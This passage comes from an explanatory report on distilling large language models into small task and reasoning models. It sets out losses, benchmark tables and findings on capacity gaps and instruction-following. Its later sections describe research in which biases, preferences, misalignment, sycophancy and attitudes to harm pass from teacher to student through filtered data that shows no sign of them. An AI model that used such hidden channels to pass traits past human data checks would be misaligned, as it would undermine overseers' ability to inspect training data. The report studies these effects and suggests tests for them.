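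Having the model label real text from the target domain worked better. This removes the divergence from the bound, because the student trains on the same kind of text it will be used on, and leaves only wrong labels as a source of error. Combining labelling with generation worked best, beating STAR by 16 to 17 F1 points on average and labelling alone by just over 3.

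## How much reasoning and instruction-following a small model can take over

Most of the task models described so far choose from a list or mark words in a text. The travel company might also want a model that writes back to the customer. It would read the fare rules, work out what moving a flight to Tuesday costs, and explain the result in two polite sentences. Such a student has to write the whole reply, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. These students are usually larger than classifiers, with up to about 30 billion parameters.

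Developers mainly test small models on two abilities. Instruction-following means doing what a written request asks, including details such as a word limit. Reasoning means reaching a correct answer through several steps that depend on each other, as in mathematics or programming.

### Training on answers, traces and the student's own attempts

The simplest method is to record the teacher's answer *y* to each prompt *x* and train the student to predict it token by token:

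$$L_{\text{answer}}=-\sum_t \log q(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here *q* is the probability the student gives to the next token, and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the part of the answer before that token. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning, whether a person or a model wrote the answers.

In training on reasoning traces, the teacher's intermediate steps *r* come before the answer, and the student learns to write both:

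$$L_{\text{trace}}=-\sum_t \log q(r_t\mid x,\,r_{<t})-\sum_t \log q(y_t\mid x,\,r,\,y_{<t})$$

Suppose a customer wants to move two tickets from a $90 fare to a $120 fare, with a change fee of $15 each. A student model trained on answers has to produce the total cost of $90 in one step. One trained on reasoning traces can first write that the fares differ by $30, that the fee makes it $45 per ticket, and that two tickets double it, and each of these steps is easy given the text before it.

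With both methods, the student trains on the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own. If it has a 1% chance of making an error at each of 200 steps, it will finish without one only 13% of the time, and the training data contain few examples of how to recover from the student's particular mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it writes itself. The teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

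Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, use a version called GKD, which mixes existing answers with the student's attempts:

$$L_{\text{GKD}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\Delta(y,x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y\sim q}\big[\Delta(\hat y,x)\big]$$

$$\Delta(y,x)=\frac1{|y|}\sum_n d\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n}),\;q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)$$

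The dataset $\mathcal D$ holds the existing answers, *ŷ* is an attempt by the student, and *λ* is the share of training that uses such attempts. The function *d* measures how far the student's probabilities *q* are from the teacher's probabilities *p*. One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is large when the student neglects tokens that the teacher considers plausible. The reverse, KL(*q*‖*p*), is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. A small student that can't reproduce all of the teacher's ways of answering may do better with the reverse form, which lets it concentrate on a few good ones. Liu and colleagues blend the two equally by comparing both models with the midpoint *m* between their probabilities:

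$$d(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

This method needs more access than the other two because it uses the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, and getting those in practice requires white-box access.

### What students copied in 2023

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT used its answers without reasoning traces. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations people posted online. Crowd workers compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best student's replies as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse.

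The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the fine-tuned model's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, but its list of differences was completely wrong.

The same researchers also trained student models for one narrow task, answering short factual questions like those in the Natural Questions benchmark. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions with answers, starting from ten seed examples. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

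| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 synthetic questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The larger student closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between its base model and ChatGPT. It probably learned few new facts from 6,000 examples, since the test covered other material. Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it gained in pretraining, which would also explain why a bigger base model helped more than extra conversations did.

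This result was encouraging for anyone building a task model, despite the paper's title. The paper's negative finding was about copying a whole assistant, and it came from experiments with base models that are now very old and training data without reasoning traces.

### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose traces users could read, together with several small students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1 by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples selected from R1's output, and reported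 that these students did better than small models trained directly by reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek did not publish the samples, so other researchers tried to build a public equivalent. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, answers and teachers. They then generated 1.2 million examples (850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science) and used them to train OpenThinker3-7B from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

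| Test | Before training | DeepSeek's 7B student | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (varied mathematics problems) | 70.8 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 (harder contest) | 2.0 | 25.0 | 42.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (programming) | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
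| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
| Average of 12 tests | 24.0 | 42.9 | 55.3 |

Style cannot explain gains this large, because a program checks the answers to the contest and programming problems. Guha and colleagues also held back AIME 2025, HMMT, the later LiveCodeBench problems and Humanity's Last Exam until they had settled on a recipe, so they could not have tuned it to those tests. The two students are harder to compare, because DeepSeek started from a different Qwen model that specialises in mathematics.

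Some of their findings differ from those for classifiers. Mixing 16 sources of programming questions gave a lower average than using the best two, 36.4 against 41.3. Asking the teacher for up to 16 answers to the same question worked about as well as finding more questions. Filtering out answers that looked wrong did not help enough to justify the smaller dataset. This may be because a long trace contains many useful steps even if its last line is wrong, whereas a model can learn little else from a film review with the wrong label.

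The experiments also measured how well students did outside the subject of their training data. To choose a teacher, Guha and colleagues trained students on 31,600 examples from a single subject. This table compares the students of QwQ-32B, the teacher they chose, with the student model before that training. The averages for the earlier model come from its published scores on the same eight tests.

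| Subject of the training questions | Code tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Code only | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics only | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |

Training on code traces raised mathematics scores by 12 points and science scores by 15. Training on mathematics traces raised science scores by 24 points, although one of the two science tests, based on an Indian engineering entrance exam, also contains mathematics problems. So the student learns, in part, a general habit of working through problems, and this carries over better than the sentiment students' knowledge of film reviews did. But the mathematics student lost 6 points on code, perhaps because it no longer wrote programs in the form the tests require. A developer who trains a model for one kind of reasoning should test the other kinds before relying on them.

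### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

R1 scores 8 to 23 points higher than QwQ-32B on two science tests and one programming test, yet student models trained on QwQ-32B's text averaged about 2 points more than those trained on R1's. Researchers use the term "capacity gap" for cases where a better teacher produces a worse student.

The most careful study of this concerns pretraining, where the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities over ordinary web text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters at Apple and fitted a formula to the results:

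$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\,\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\,\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

*L<sub>S</sub>* and *L<sub>T</sub>* are the student's and teacher's losses on real text, so lower is better. *N<sub>S</sub>* is the student's number of parameters, and *D<sub>S</sub>* is the number of tokens it trains on. *L̃<sub>S</sub>* is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are fitted positive constants.

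The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or sees more text, and a student with unlimited size and text would match the teacher's loss exactly. The two factors before that bracket grow as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to imitate. At first the improvement in *L<sub>T</sub>* outweighs this growth, and a better teacher produces a better student. Beyond a certain point the growth outweighs the improvement, and a better teacher produces a worse student. That point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with *L̃<sub>S</sub>*, so the relevant gap between teacher and student is in learning ability rather than in size alone. A large teacher trained briefly and a smaller one trained for longer are equally useful if their losses are equal.

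Larger students can therefore use stronger teachers. Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training catches up with distillation once there is enough text or computing power, and that training a teacher just to produce one student is never worth the computing power it takes. They measured loss on web text, so a developer can't use their formula to tell which teacher will write the best fare calculations.

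Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for the same effect in reasoning traces. They trained students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. Some solutions were short, and others were long traces in which the teacher expresses doubt and checks its own work. A separate comparison used solutions written by a 72-billion-parameter model and by a 3-billion-parameter one. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

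| Student (Qwen2.5) | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, and the 32-billion student learned far more from long ones. The teacher's size had a weaker effect, which disappeared at 3 billion. Training on long solutions most changed how the students ranked tokens like "wait" and "But". The smallest models may have learned the style of careful reasoning without knowing enough mathematics to use it, much as the 2023 students learned ChatGPT's tone. Consistent with this explanation, the gap between the results of short and long solutions was smaller for a 1.5-billion model specialised in mathematics than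 for a general one of the same size.

The cut-off of 3 billion parameters is probably not fixed. DeepSeek used over a hundred times as many examples for students as small as 1.5 billion parameters, and 7,500 long traces may be too few for a small model. When trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, the 3-billion student scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

*Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adapting the lessons to the student. Its method divides a subject into small topics, picks those where the student scores at least 30% below the teacher, and orders them by their dependencies. The teacher then writes examples at a suitable level, and the student moves on once it reaches 90% of the teacher's score. The method improved results on the MATH benchmark by 19.2% over competing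 methods. On DollyEval, a test of everyday instructions, students with less than a tenth of the teacher's parameters kept 94.7% of the teacher's score.

The QwQ-32B result needs a different or additional explanation. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, has only 14 billion parameters, and its students averaged 29 to 31 points, compared with about 42 for R1's, so a weaker teacher is not better in itself. QwQ-32B comes from the same family as the student, so the student may have learned its way of writing more easily. For now, trying several teachers on a small dataset looks more reliable than choosing one by its strength.

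### What distillation adds to instruction-following

Liu and colleagues tested how much a teacher adds when a developer already has good training data. They used Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,000 instructions with responses. The teacher was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which they first trained on the same examples as the students. Each student either learned from the responses alone or went on to distillation with the GKD loss, with half of the distillation done on the student's own attempts. The scores below average five tests: two of instruction-following, one of mixed reasoning, one of graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro, which covers knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

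| Student | 10,000 examples: responses alone | With distillation | 80,000: responses alone | With distillation | 939,000: responses alone | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 17.4 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| 3B | 26.9 | 29.3 | 36.6 | 36.1 | 40.7 | 40.8 |
| 8B | 42.6 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 51.6 | 51.5 |

Even with all the data, the best student scored 15 points below the teacher's 66.4. Liu and colleagues say distillation added up to 5 points at 10,000 examples, but their detailed averages show gains of only 0.6 to 2.4. Either way, most of the benefit had disappeared by 80,000 examples. Distillation on the full dataset didn't help Qwen2.5 either, as a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.2 with it and 51.2 with ordinary training.

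The researchers suspected that the student had nothing left to learn from the teacher, since both had learned from the same responses. To check, they compared the student's loss during distillation with that of a frozen copy on the same batches. The trained student's loss was often no lower than the frozen copy's. They then switched to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the teacher, which Meta had trained on much more varied data. With this teacher, the student's advantage over its frozen copy kept growing, and its average test score rose by about 4 points, to roughly 55.5.

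The results of *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) fit this account. The paper used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as its own teacher and tested seven lengths of training attempt. The model's average score on four mathematics contests was 48.5 before training and between 48.3 and 50.0 afterward.

A developer who buys text from a frontier model is normally in a better position, because that teacher was trained on data the student was not. The travel company would also have far fewer than 80,000 examples. Liu and colleagues tested this situation too, with about 1,000 human-labelled examples for each of three narrow tasks. The teacher wrote and answered 100,000 further inputs. The students trained on these first and were then distilled on the real examples.

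| Task | 1B, real data | 1B, synthetic data first | 8B, real data | 8B, synthetic data first | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese–English translation | 68.0 | 78.7 | 82.9 | 83.6 | 86.3 |
| Summarising conversations | 37.0 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 44.3 | 45.0 |
| School science questions | 26.7 | 70.3 | 78.0 | 85.7 | 91.4 |

The summarising scores measure word overlap with a human summary, so scores should be compared only within each row. The 1-billion-parameter student gained most, especially on the science questions, where it had started close to guessing. With synthetic data, its summarising matched that of an 8-billion-parameter student trained only on real data, and it came within 4 to 8 points of that student on the other two tasks. Distillation on the real examples alone helped it much less, raising its science score only from 26.7 to 38.1. For these tasks, the extra text mattered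 more than the choice of loss, and most of the benefit came from the first part of that text.

When trained on synthetic data first, the 8-billion-parameter students lag their teacher by only about 1 to 6 points on these tasks, while the general student of the same size was 15 points behind. A small model seems to take over a narrow task much more easily than general instruction-following.

### Skills and stored facts

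Averaging the scores in Liu's experiments hides two opposite trends. As the training set for the 8-billion-parameter student grew from 10,000 to 939,000 responses, its score for following precise instructions rose from 49.0 to 69.5, while its MMLU-Pro score fell from 38.4 to 34.7. Distillation did not change either trend.

In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) found a similar split across languages. They had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write conversations and translate instructions for 54 languages with little online text, such as Maori and Tatar. They then trained a separate copy of a small IBM model for each language. On average, scores rose by 9.9 points on questions about a supplied passage and 8.8 on sorting texts by topic, but only 1.9 on questions the model had to answer from memory.

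The tests did not all cover the same languages, but the 14 languages that the researchers studied most closely show the same pattern. Scores rose by 7.0 points on questions about a passage and 1.6 points on questions answered from memory. These gains required the full dataset of 34,000 to 50,000 examples. Smaller sets, averaging 6.5 million tokens, barely changed most scores.

Skills may transfer more easily than facts because the student can reuse a skill on every input, while each fact needs its own place in the parameters. Ten thousand worked fare calculations all teach the same method, whereas learning ten thousand facts about airports barely helps the student with an airport it hasn't seen. A small model can also store less than its teacher, and the synthetic data can include only a tiny part of what the teacher learned in pretraining.

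The division between method and knowledge isn't entirely clean, however. OpenThinker3's score more than doubled on graduate-level science questions, which require knowledge as well as method. The model probably already had much of that knowledge and learned to apply it. If so, its failure to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks about very obscure subjects, would be because it had never learned the relevant facts. But scores near 10% are so low that guessing could account for much of them.

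A developer can often avoid the problem by giving the student the facts. The travel company's fare rules change every season, so training them into any model would be unwise. If the program puts the relevant rules in the prompt, the student only has to read and apply them, and reading a passage is one of the abilities that transferred well.

### Small reasoning models in late 2026

Small models have improved quickly since OpenThinker3. The company webAI fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter IBM model on reasoning traces and then applied reinforcement learning. Le Fil IA's *webAI lance TwIL-8B, un modèle de raisonnement de 8,8 milliards de paramètres* (2026) reports that the resulting model, TwIL-8B, scores 88.3 on AIME 2025, slightly above Google's Gemma 4 31B at 87.1 and 35 points above OpenThinker3. Because those contest problems have been public since early 2025, later models may have seen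 them in training. Results on newer problems suggest that much of the progress is real. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used in the self-distillation experiments averages 55.0 on AIME 2026, which was held after the model's release, and 45.8 on AIME 2025. The 7-billion-parameter model from which OpenThinker3 started scored 8.0 on AIME 2025.

Models this small run on ordinary hardware. NVIDIA (2026) designed Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B to need about 4 gigabytes of memory. It is a conversational model that can call other software and switch its reasoning on or off. At the upper end of the range, Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that beats one four times its size on the average of 25 tests. It did best at web research and at answering from long documents. Answering from memory remained weak and had hardly improved, even though the company's methods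 went well beyond copying a teacher.

On-policy distillation also has limits at this size. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), it raised a 4-billion-parameter student's majority-vote accuracy over several attempts from 65.6% to 79.2%. But the trained students' single-attempt accuracy was still 10 to 19 percentage points below the share of problems they had solved at least once in several attempts before training. Much of the gain could therefore come from more reliably solving problems that the student could already solve sometimes.

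It is hard to say how much of the recent progress is due to distillation, because developers now combine it with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation's contribution to leading open models is shrinking. In Lambert's account, developers start off the reasoning behaviour by fine-tuning on roughly a million prompts with a stronger model's answers and traces, then run long rounds of filtering and reinforcement learning. Lambert expects a frontier teacher to help most when a model enters a new field, such as research physics, where the teacher is far ahead. Beren Millidge (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, takes a similar view and adds that a model can also start without a teacher by training on the best of its own attempts, although this uses more computing power.

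Both were writing about large Chinese models, and the evidence for small ones somewhat favours traces over reinforcement learning. OpenThinker3 gained 31 points on the 12-test average from traces alone. Two other 7-billion-parameter models, AceReason and Skywork, started from DeepSeek's student model, which scored 42.9, and reached 52.9 and 51.6 through reinforcement learning, still below OpenThinker3. DeepSeek's comparison also favoured traces for small models. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful attempts, and a weak model produces few of them on hard problems. Adding reinforcement learning to traces took TwIL-8B much further than either method alone had taken a small model by 2025, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

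Lambert's point about teachers does apply to small students. The groups behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, another fully open model, have found it very hard to replace their old teachers with the strongest current ones, and a smaller model often teaches better. If that continues, a developer who wants a small reasoning model may lose little by using an open-weight teacher, which provides both traces and probabilities, instead of a frontier model whose provider hides the traces.

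## Whether preferences, biases and safeguards pass to the small model

Gudibande and colleagues trained student models on ChatGPT's conversations, and the students picked up its use of lists and its authoritative tone, whether or not their answers were right. Students can also pick up a teacher's stereotypes, preferences and attitude to risk, and an accuracy test may not reveal this. Sometimes the cause is visible in the training text, for instance when the teacher writes almost every nurse as a woman. In other experiments, students acquired a trait from text in which neither people nor language models could find any sign of it.

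### Bias that readers can see in the data

Suppose a recruitment firm wants a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession. In the teacher's synthetic biographies, 90% of nurses are women and 90% of software engineers are men. "She" is therefore nine times as common in nurses' biographies as in engineers', and a classifier that learns these frequencies will multiply the odds of "nurse" over "engineer" by nine when the word appears. If the true shares were 80%, the right factor would be four. The classifier would then mistake too many female engineers for nurses, even if every synthetic label was correct.

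Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested this kind of effect on six professions. They mixed real biographies with ones that Llama 3.1 8B had written, varying the generated share from 0 to 50% of 3,600 training examples, and trained the same model on each mixture. They then tested the trained models on 300 real biographies per profession, half of them of women. With every type and amount of bias they tried, accuracy rose for men's biographies and fell for women's. The trained models also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, with a larger increase for men.

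Most of the prompts asked for biased text on purpose, but the widest disparities in hiring recommendations came from a neutral prompt that contained no gender cues and did not ask for a balance of men and women. A developer therefore can't rely on neutral wording. It is safer to make gender an attribute in the prompt and request equal numbers of men and women for each label. In the example above, this would reduce the factor from nine to one, though other stereotyped details could remain.

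In the results for culture, scores on tasks such as detecting hate speech improved when 10 or 20% of the training text was biased, perhaps because the extra text gave the model more examples of each culture. Scores fell on tasks closer to the bias, such as detecting misogyny.

The model in these experiments learned from its own output and was no smaller than its teacher. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* provides evidence about small classifiers. In this 2025 study, language models were prompted with example table rows, some deliberately biased, and wrote new rows like them. The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees, on the new rows. On Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, the classifier weakened the injected bias but did not remove it. A random forest shares no parameters or vocabulary with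 a language model, so the bias must have come from the content of the data.

Systematic label errors also pass to the student, because averaging over similar texts cancels only random mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation transferred a teacher's wrong answers disproportionately, and that this imbalance grew as training relied more on the teacher.

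Bias can get worse if a company uses each model to produce data for the next. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained models repeatedly on synthetic biographies. Gaps between demographic groups widened even as the models got better at predicting text, so the usual signs of declining quality would have come too late to warn of the widening gaps.

A developer can look for such bias by changing only the name or pronouns in real test messages and counting how often the student's label changes. This requires no access to the teacher and no new human labels.

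### Preferences carried by numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) reported that a trait can pass to a student model through data that never mention it. The researchers gave a GPT-4.1 model a hidden instruction to love owls, then asked it to write sequences of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". A program deleted any output that broke a strict number format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the owl instruction.

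When asked, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. Training on numbers could itself change a model's answers, but both students had that training, so the comparison shows that the teacher's preference made the difference. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning traces instead of numbers.

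Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filter had missed some reference to owls. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, put the data in a model's prompt instead of training a model on it, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

A more worrying trait, misalignment, also passed from teacher to student. One teacher gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after it was fine-tuned on insecure code. Students trained on its number sequences also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. So did students trained on its reasoning traces, although the researchers kept only traces that reached the correct answer and showed no misalignment. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned. Checking the final answers of a reasoning dataset is therefore not enough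 to rule out this kind of transfer.

Useful skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, while a control student stayed at the base model's 26.6% accuracy.

A student may also acquire a trait that differs from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much the student's probability of giving each possible answer rose. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of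 the teacher's favourite. A developer who tests only for the trait they know about could easily miss a related one.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher have the same starting weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher. The simplest case uses squared error as the loss. Let *δ* be the small change in parameters that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. A gradient step of size *η* changes the student's parameters by

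$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge 0$$

The dot product is positive when the student moves in the teacher's direction. Here it is proportional to a square, so it can't be negative, whatever the training inputs are about. It is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect the teacher's outputs for those inputs.

The calculation fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did. The difference between the two models' outputs then reflects all the ways they differ, and the same parameter can have a different function in each. The theorem also covers only a single small step, not how strong the trait will become after thousands of steps on sampled text.

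An experiment with small image classifiers supports the general idea. A student model learned to recognise handwritten digits even though it saw no digits in training and was trained only on teacher outputs other than the scores for the ten digit classes.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for what the student learns inside a language model. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, shifts its behaviour towards a trait. They calculated one as the average difference that the hidden instruction makes:

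$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

Here *h* is the activation, *x* is a request for numbers, and *s* is the instruction before it. Training on the teacher's numbers moved the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the trait barely transferred. Resetting the corresponding part of the trained student's activations removed over half of the trait.

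This also helps to predict which preferences will pass. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to the untrained model never produced the preference, and students did not acquire it from the numbers either.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the effect depends on how the student is trained. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that LoRA causes the effect, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

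Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirmed the difference but not the explanation. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA matrices named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on all its parameters. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting how much a model can change favours simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. Small projects often combine LoRA with about 10,000 examples, a setting where the effect can be strong.

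### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not pass its preference to a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. Blank and colleagues explain such failures by saying that different models represent the same concept with different directions. Their evidence is indirect because they tested whether a model's steering vector helped it predict another model's text, but did not train students across families. An OLMo model's steering vector made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

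In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students and found transfer between different models. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column of the table gives the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
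|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these counts are far above what chance would produce, so shared starting weights are not necessary. But the typical gain between different models was tiny, even counting only the students that showed a gain. The strongest cases for Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

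The numbers may also carry the preference in more than one way. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across its responses, most of the transfer disappeared, which suggests the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. Pythia students still showed 40 to 92% of the original transfer, but OLMo students showed only 5 to 36%.

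Ordinary language carries traits between models more easily. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model is told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers everyday questions. A filter and a judge model remove every answer that seems to refer to the favoured thing, yet students from other model families still acquire the preference when trained on the rest. Later investigators found that the remaining text contained faint traces of the preference that people and judge models could often identify. If those traces explain the result, the students learn from meaning that the filter missed, and they do not need to share weights with the teacher.

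The choice of examples can also carry a trait. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, studied datasets that pair each question with a preferred and a rejected answer. Their method selects the pairs that best fit a given trait, without writing any new text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method to select data for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and for misalignment. Different student models trained on the selected pairs all showed more of the chosen trait than students trained on random pairs. The paper also introduced a way to search for an instruction that would explain a dataset. The search recovered the hidden traits from the selected data and almost always returned a generic instruction for the random data.

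In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) report the experiment closest to ordinary distillation. They prepared two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3. One was more willing than the original to risk harm to people to reach a business goal, and the other was less willing. Both answered the same science and technical questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

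The students then faced workplace scenarios with a choice between reaching a goal and avoiding harm. A Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters avoided the harmful option 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. The figures for IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, from a different model family, were 51.5% and 28.1%. The students did not differ consistently in how often they refused harmful requests, so the teachers had passed on a particular attitude to risk rather than safety in general.

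Part of the effect came from the roughly 2% of positions in the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, but the gap between the Qwen students only from 27.7 to 19.6. The effect remained even when another model rewrote all the answers. A pair of teachers based on a Mistral model had much less influence, and almost none on Granite. The risk therefore extends to students from other families, but it varies a lot between pairs, and the researchers had deliberately made these teachers differ.

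### What a task model is likely to inherit

A BERT-type classifier trained on the output of another company's model has different starting weights, a different architecture and usually a different vocabulary from its teacher. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, and the number experiments suggest that any hidden signal would be weak. The classifier also has few ways to express a general trait. If it sorts flight enquiries, for example, it can't name a favourite animal. A trait would matter only if it changed the labels, such as when a teacher that favoured one airline treated complaints about it as minor. The travel company could test for this by changing the airline's name in real complaints. Visible bias and consistent label errors therefore seem much more important for such a classifier than subliminal learning. This is an inference, because the language experiments above used students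 that write text.

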